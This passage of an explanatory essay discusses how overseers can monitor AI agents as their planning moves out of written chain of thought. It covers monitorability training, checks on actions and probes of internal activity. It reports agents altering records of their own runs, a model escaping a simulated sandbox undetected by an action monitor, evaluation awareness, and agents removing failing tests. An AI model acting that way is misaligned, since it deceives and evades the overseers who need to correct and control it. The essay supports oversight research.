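One response is to preserve written reasoning while it is still informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect this reasoning. Such decisions would include penalising an agent for each token of its plan, as Paglieri and colleagues did, or gradually deleting its reasoning from the training examples. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, makes a related argument from law, that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

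There is good evidence that the written reasoning is worth keeping. Even for Astra, OpenAI reported that when agents tried to alter the records of their own runs, their reasoning about it was still transparent. But avoiding training that shortens reasoning can only preserve what the agent writes. It doesn't let an overseer check planning that has already moved into the parameters, and it won't stop better pretraining from shortening the reasoning too. Length alone is also a poor target, since the wordiest of Paglieri and colleagues' trained Crafter agents scored lowest.

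Developers may not be able to count on one another's restraint, either. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the position paper, which also asked developers to report how monitorable their models are. OpenAI did report the decline in its system card, as the paper asked, but released the model anyway.

Further training may restore some of what training removes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning helps predict the output. If an answer has a probability of 0.2 given the question alone and 0.8 given the question and the reasoning, the reasoning supplies two bits of information about it (log₂ 4 = 2). The method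 needs no monitor or labelled examples of misbehaviour, so it doesn't train the model against the monitor that overseers rely on.

The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning they or others had deliberately made less monitorable, including one trained to compress its chain of thought. Monitorability improved in all three, which is encouraging for anyone who has finetuned an agent to write less. However, a reviewer may be able to predict an action from the agent's reasoning without learning the real reason for it. "I will remove the outdated tests" makes the removal easy to predict but doesn't help the reviewer understand why the agent did it. And letting Tsilivis and colleagues' counter networks write again after they had internalised their steps did not make them reliable again, so a restored plan may describe the agent's behaviour without improving it.

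### Judging agents by what they do

Overseers can also check the agent's actions and results instead of its plan. This works equally well for written and internalised planning, because an agent fixing the date bug has to edit files and run commands either way. Tests can show whether the patch works, and permissions can stop the agent from touching other teams' code. Planning conventions are also visible in the trajectory.

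On long runs, an agent's behaviour can reveal that something is missing from its approach, even if no one sees a plan. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present software that divides an agent's record into phases and links each label to the steps behind it. They applied it to a test in which agents carried out AI research, and found that the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and writing the manuscript, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses.

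That run produced almost 13 million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read it, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token. Overseers therefore rely on other models to summarise such records, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that this gives evaluators' own choices a lot of room to shape the conclusions.

The greater difficulty is that an overseer often can't tell what an agent's actions are for until late in the task. For example, an agent fixing a date bug would start by reading the files that handle dates, whether its repair was going to be good or bad. An overseer who checks only actions may have to wait for the harmful step. That is acceptable if she can undo it, but much less so if the agent has sent an email or deleted a database.

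AISI's tests suggest that monitoring actions alone is also becoming less reliable. AISI had models try to leave a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what an agent can reach) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so these rates are not estimates of what the released model would do.

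Another weakness of tests before release is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one set of tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI presumably learned this from the model's written reasoning. If the model had considered the question without writing it down, its behaviour might have looked reassuring, and the evaluators would have had less reason to doubt it.

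### Reading the network instead

Of these approaches, only tools that read internal activity could in principle check an internalised plan before the agent acts on it. So far, researchers have confirmed only plans that reach a few words ahead, so a reviewer can't yet use such a tool to find out which files the agent intends to change.

Showing that an agent has a latent plan takes causal evidence, but an overseer may not need that much, because an alarm only has to predict trouble reliably. If a probe could detect, while an agent was still reading files, that the agent was likely to remove failing tests, it would be useful even if no one understood how the network used the information the probe measured. But a probe that relies only on a correlation may stop working after the next round of finetuning, so developers would have to keep retesting it against known cases.

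Written reasoning could help with that by supplying some of the known cases. The two approaches may also reinforce each other in training, since Bakker and Anwar found that their method made both probes and monitors that read the text better at predicting unsafe responses.

These tools could also be useful after an incident. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigator with the model's parameters and the full text of a run can put the text through the network again, recompute the network's internal activity at each step and look for an unwritten plan, even if nobody looked for one during the run. For closed models, only the developer can do this or allow others to. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI was not yet using such techniques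 as a backup when it released Astra, though it was increasing its investment in alternatives to reading the chain of thought.
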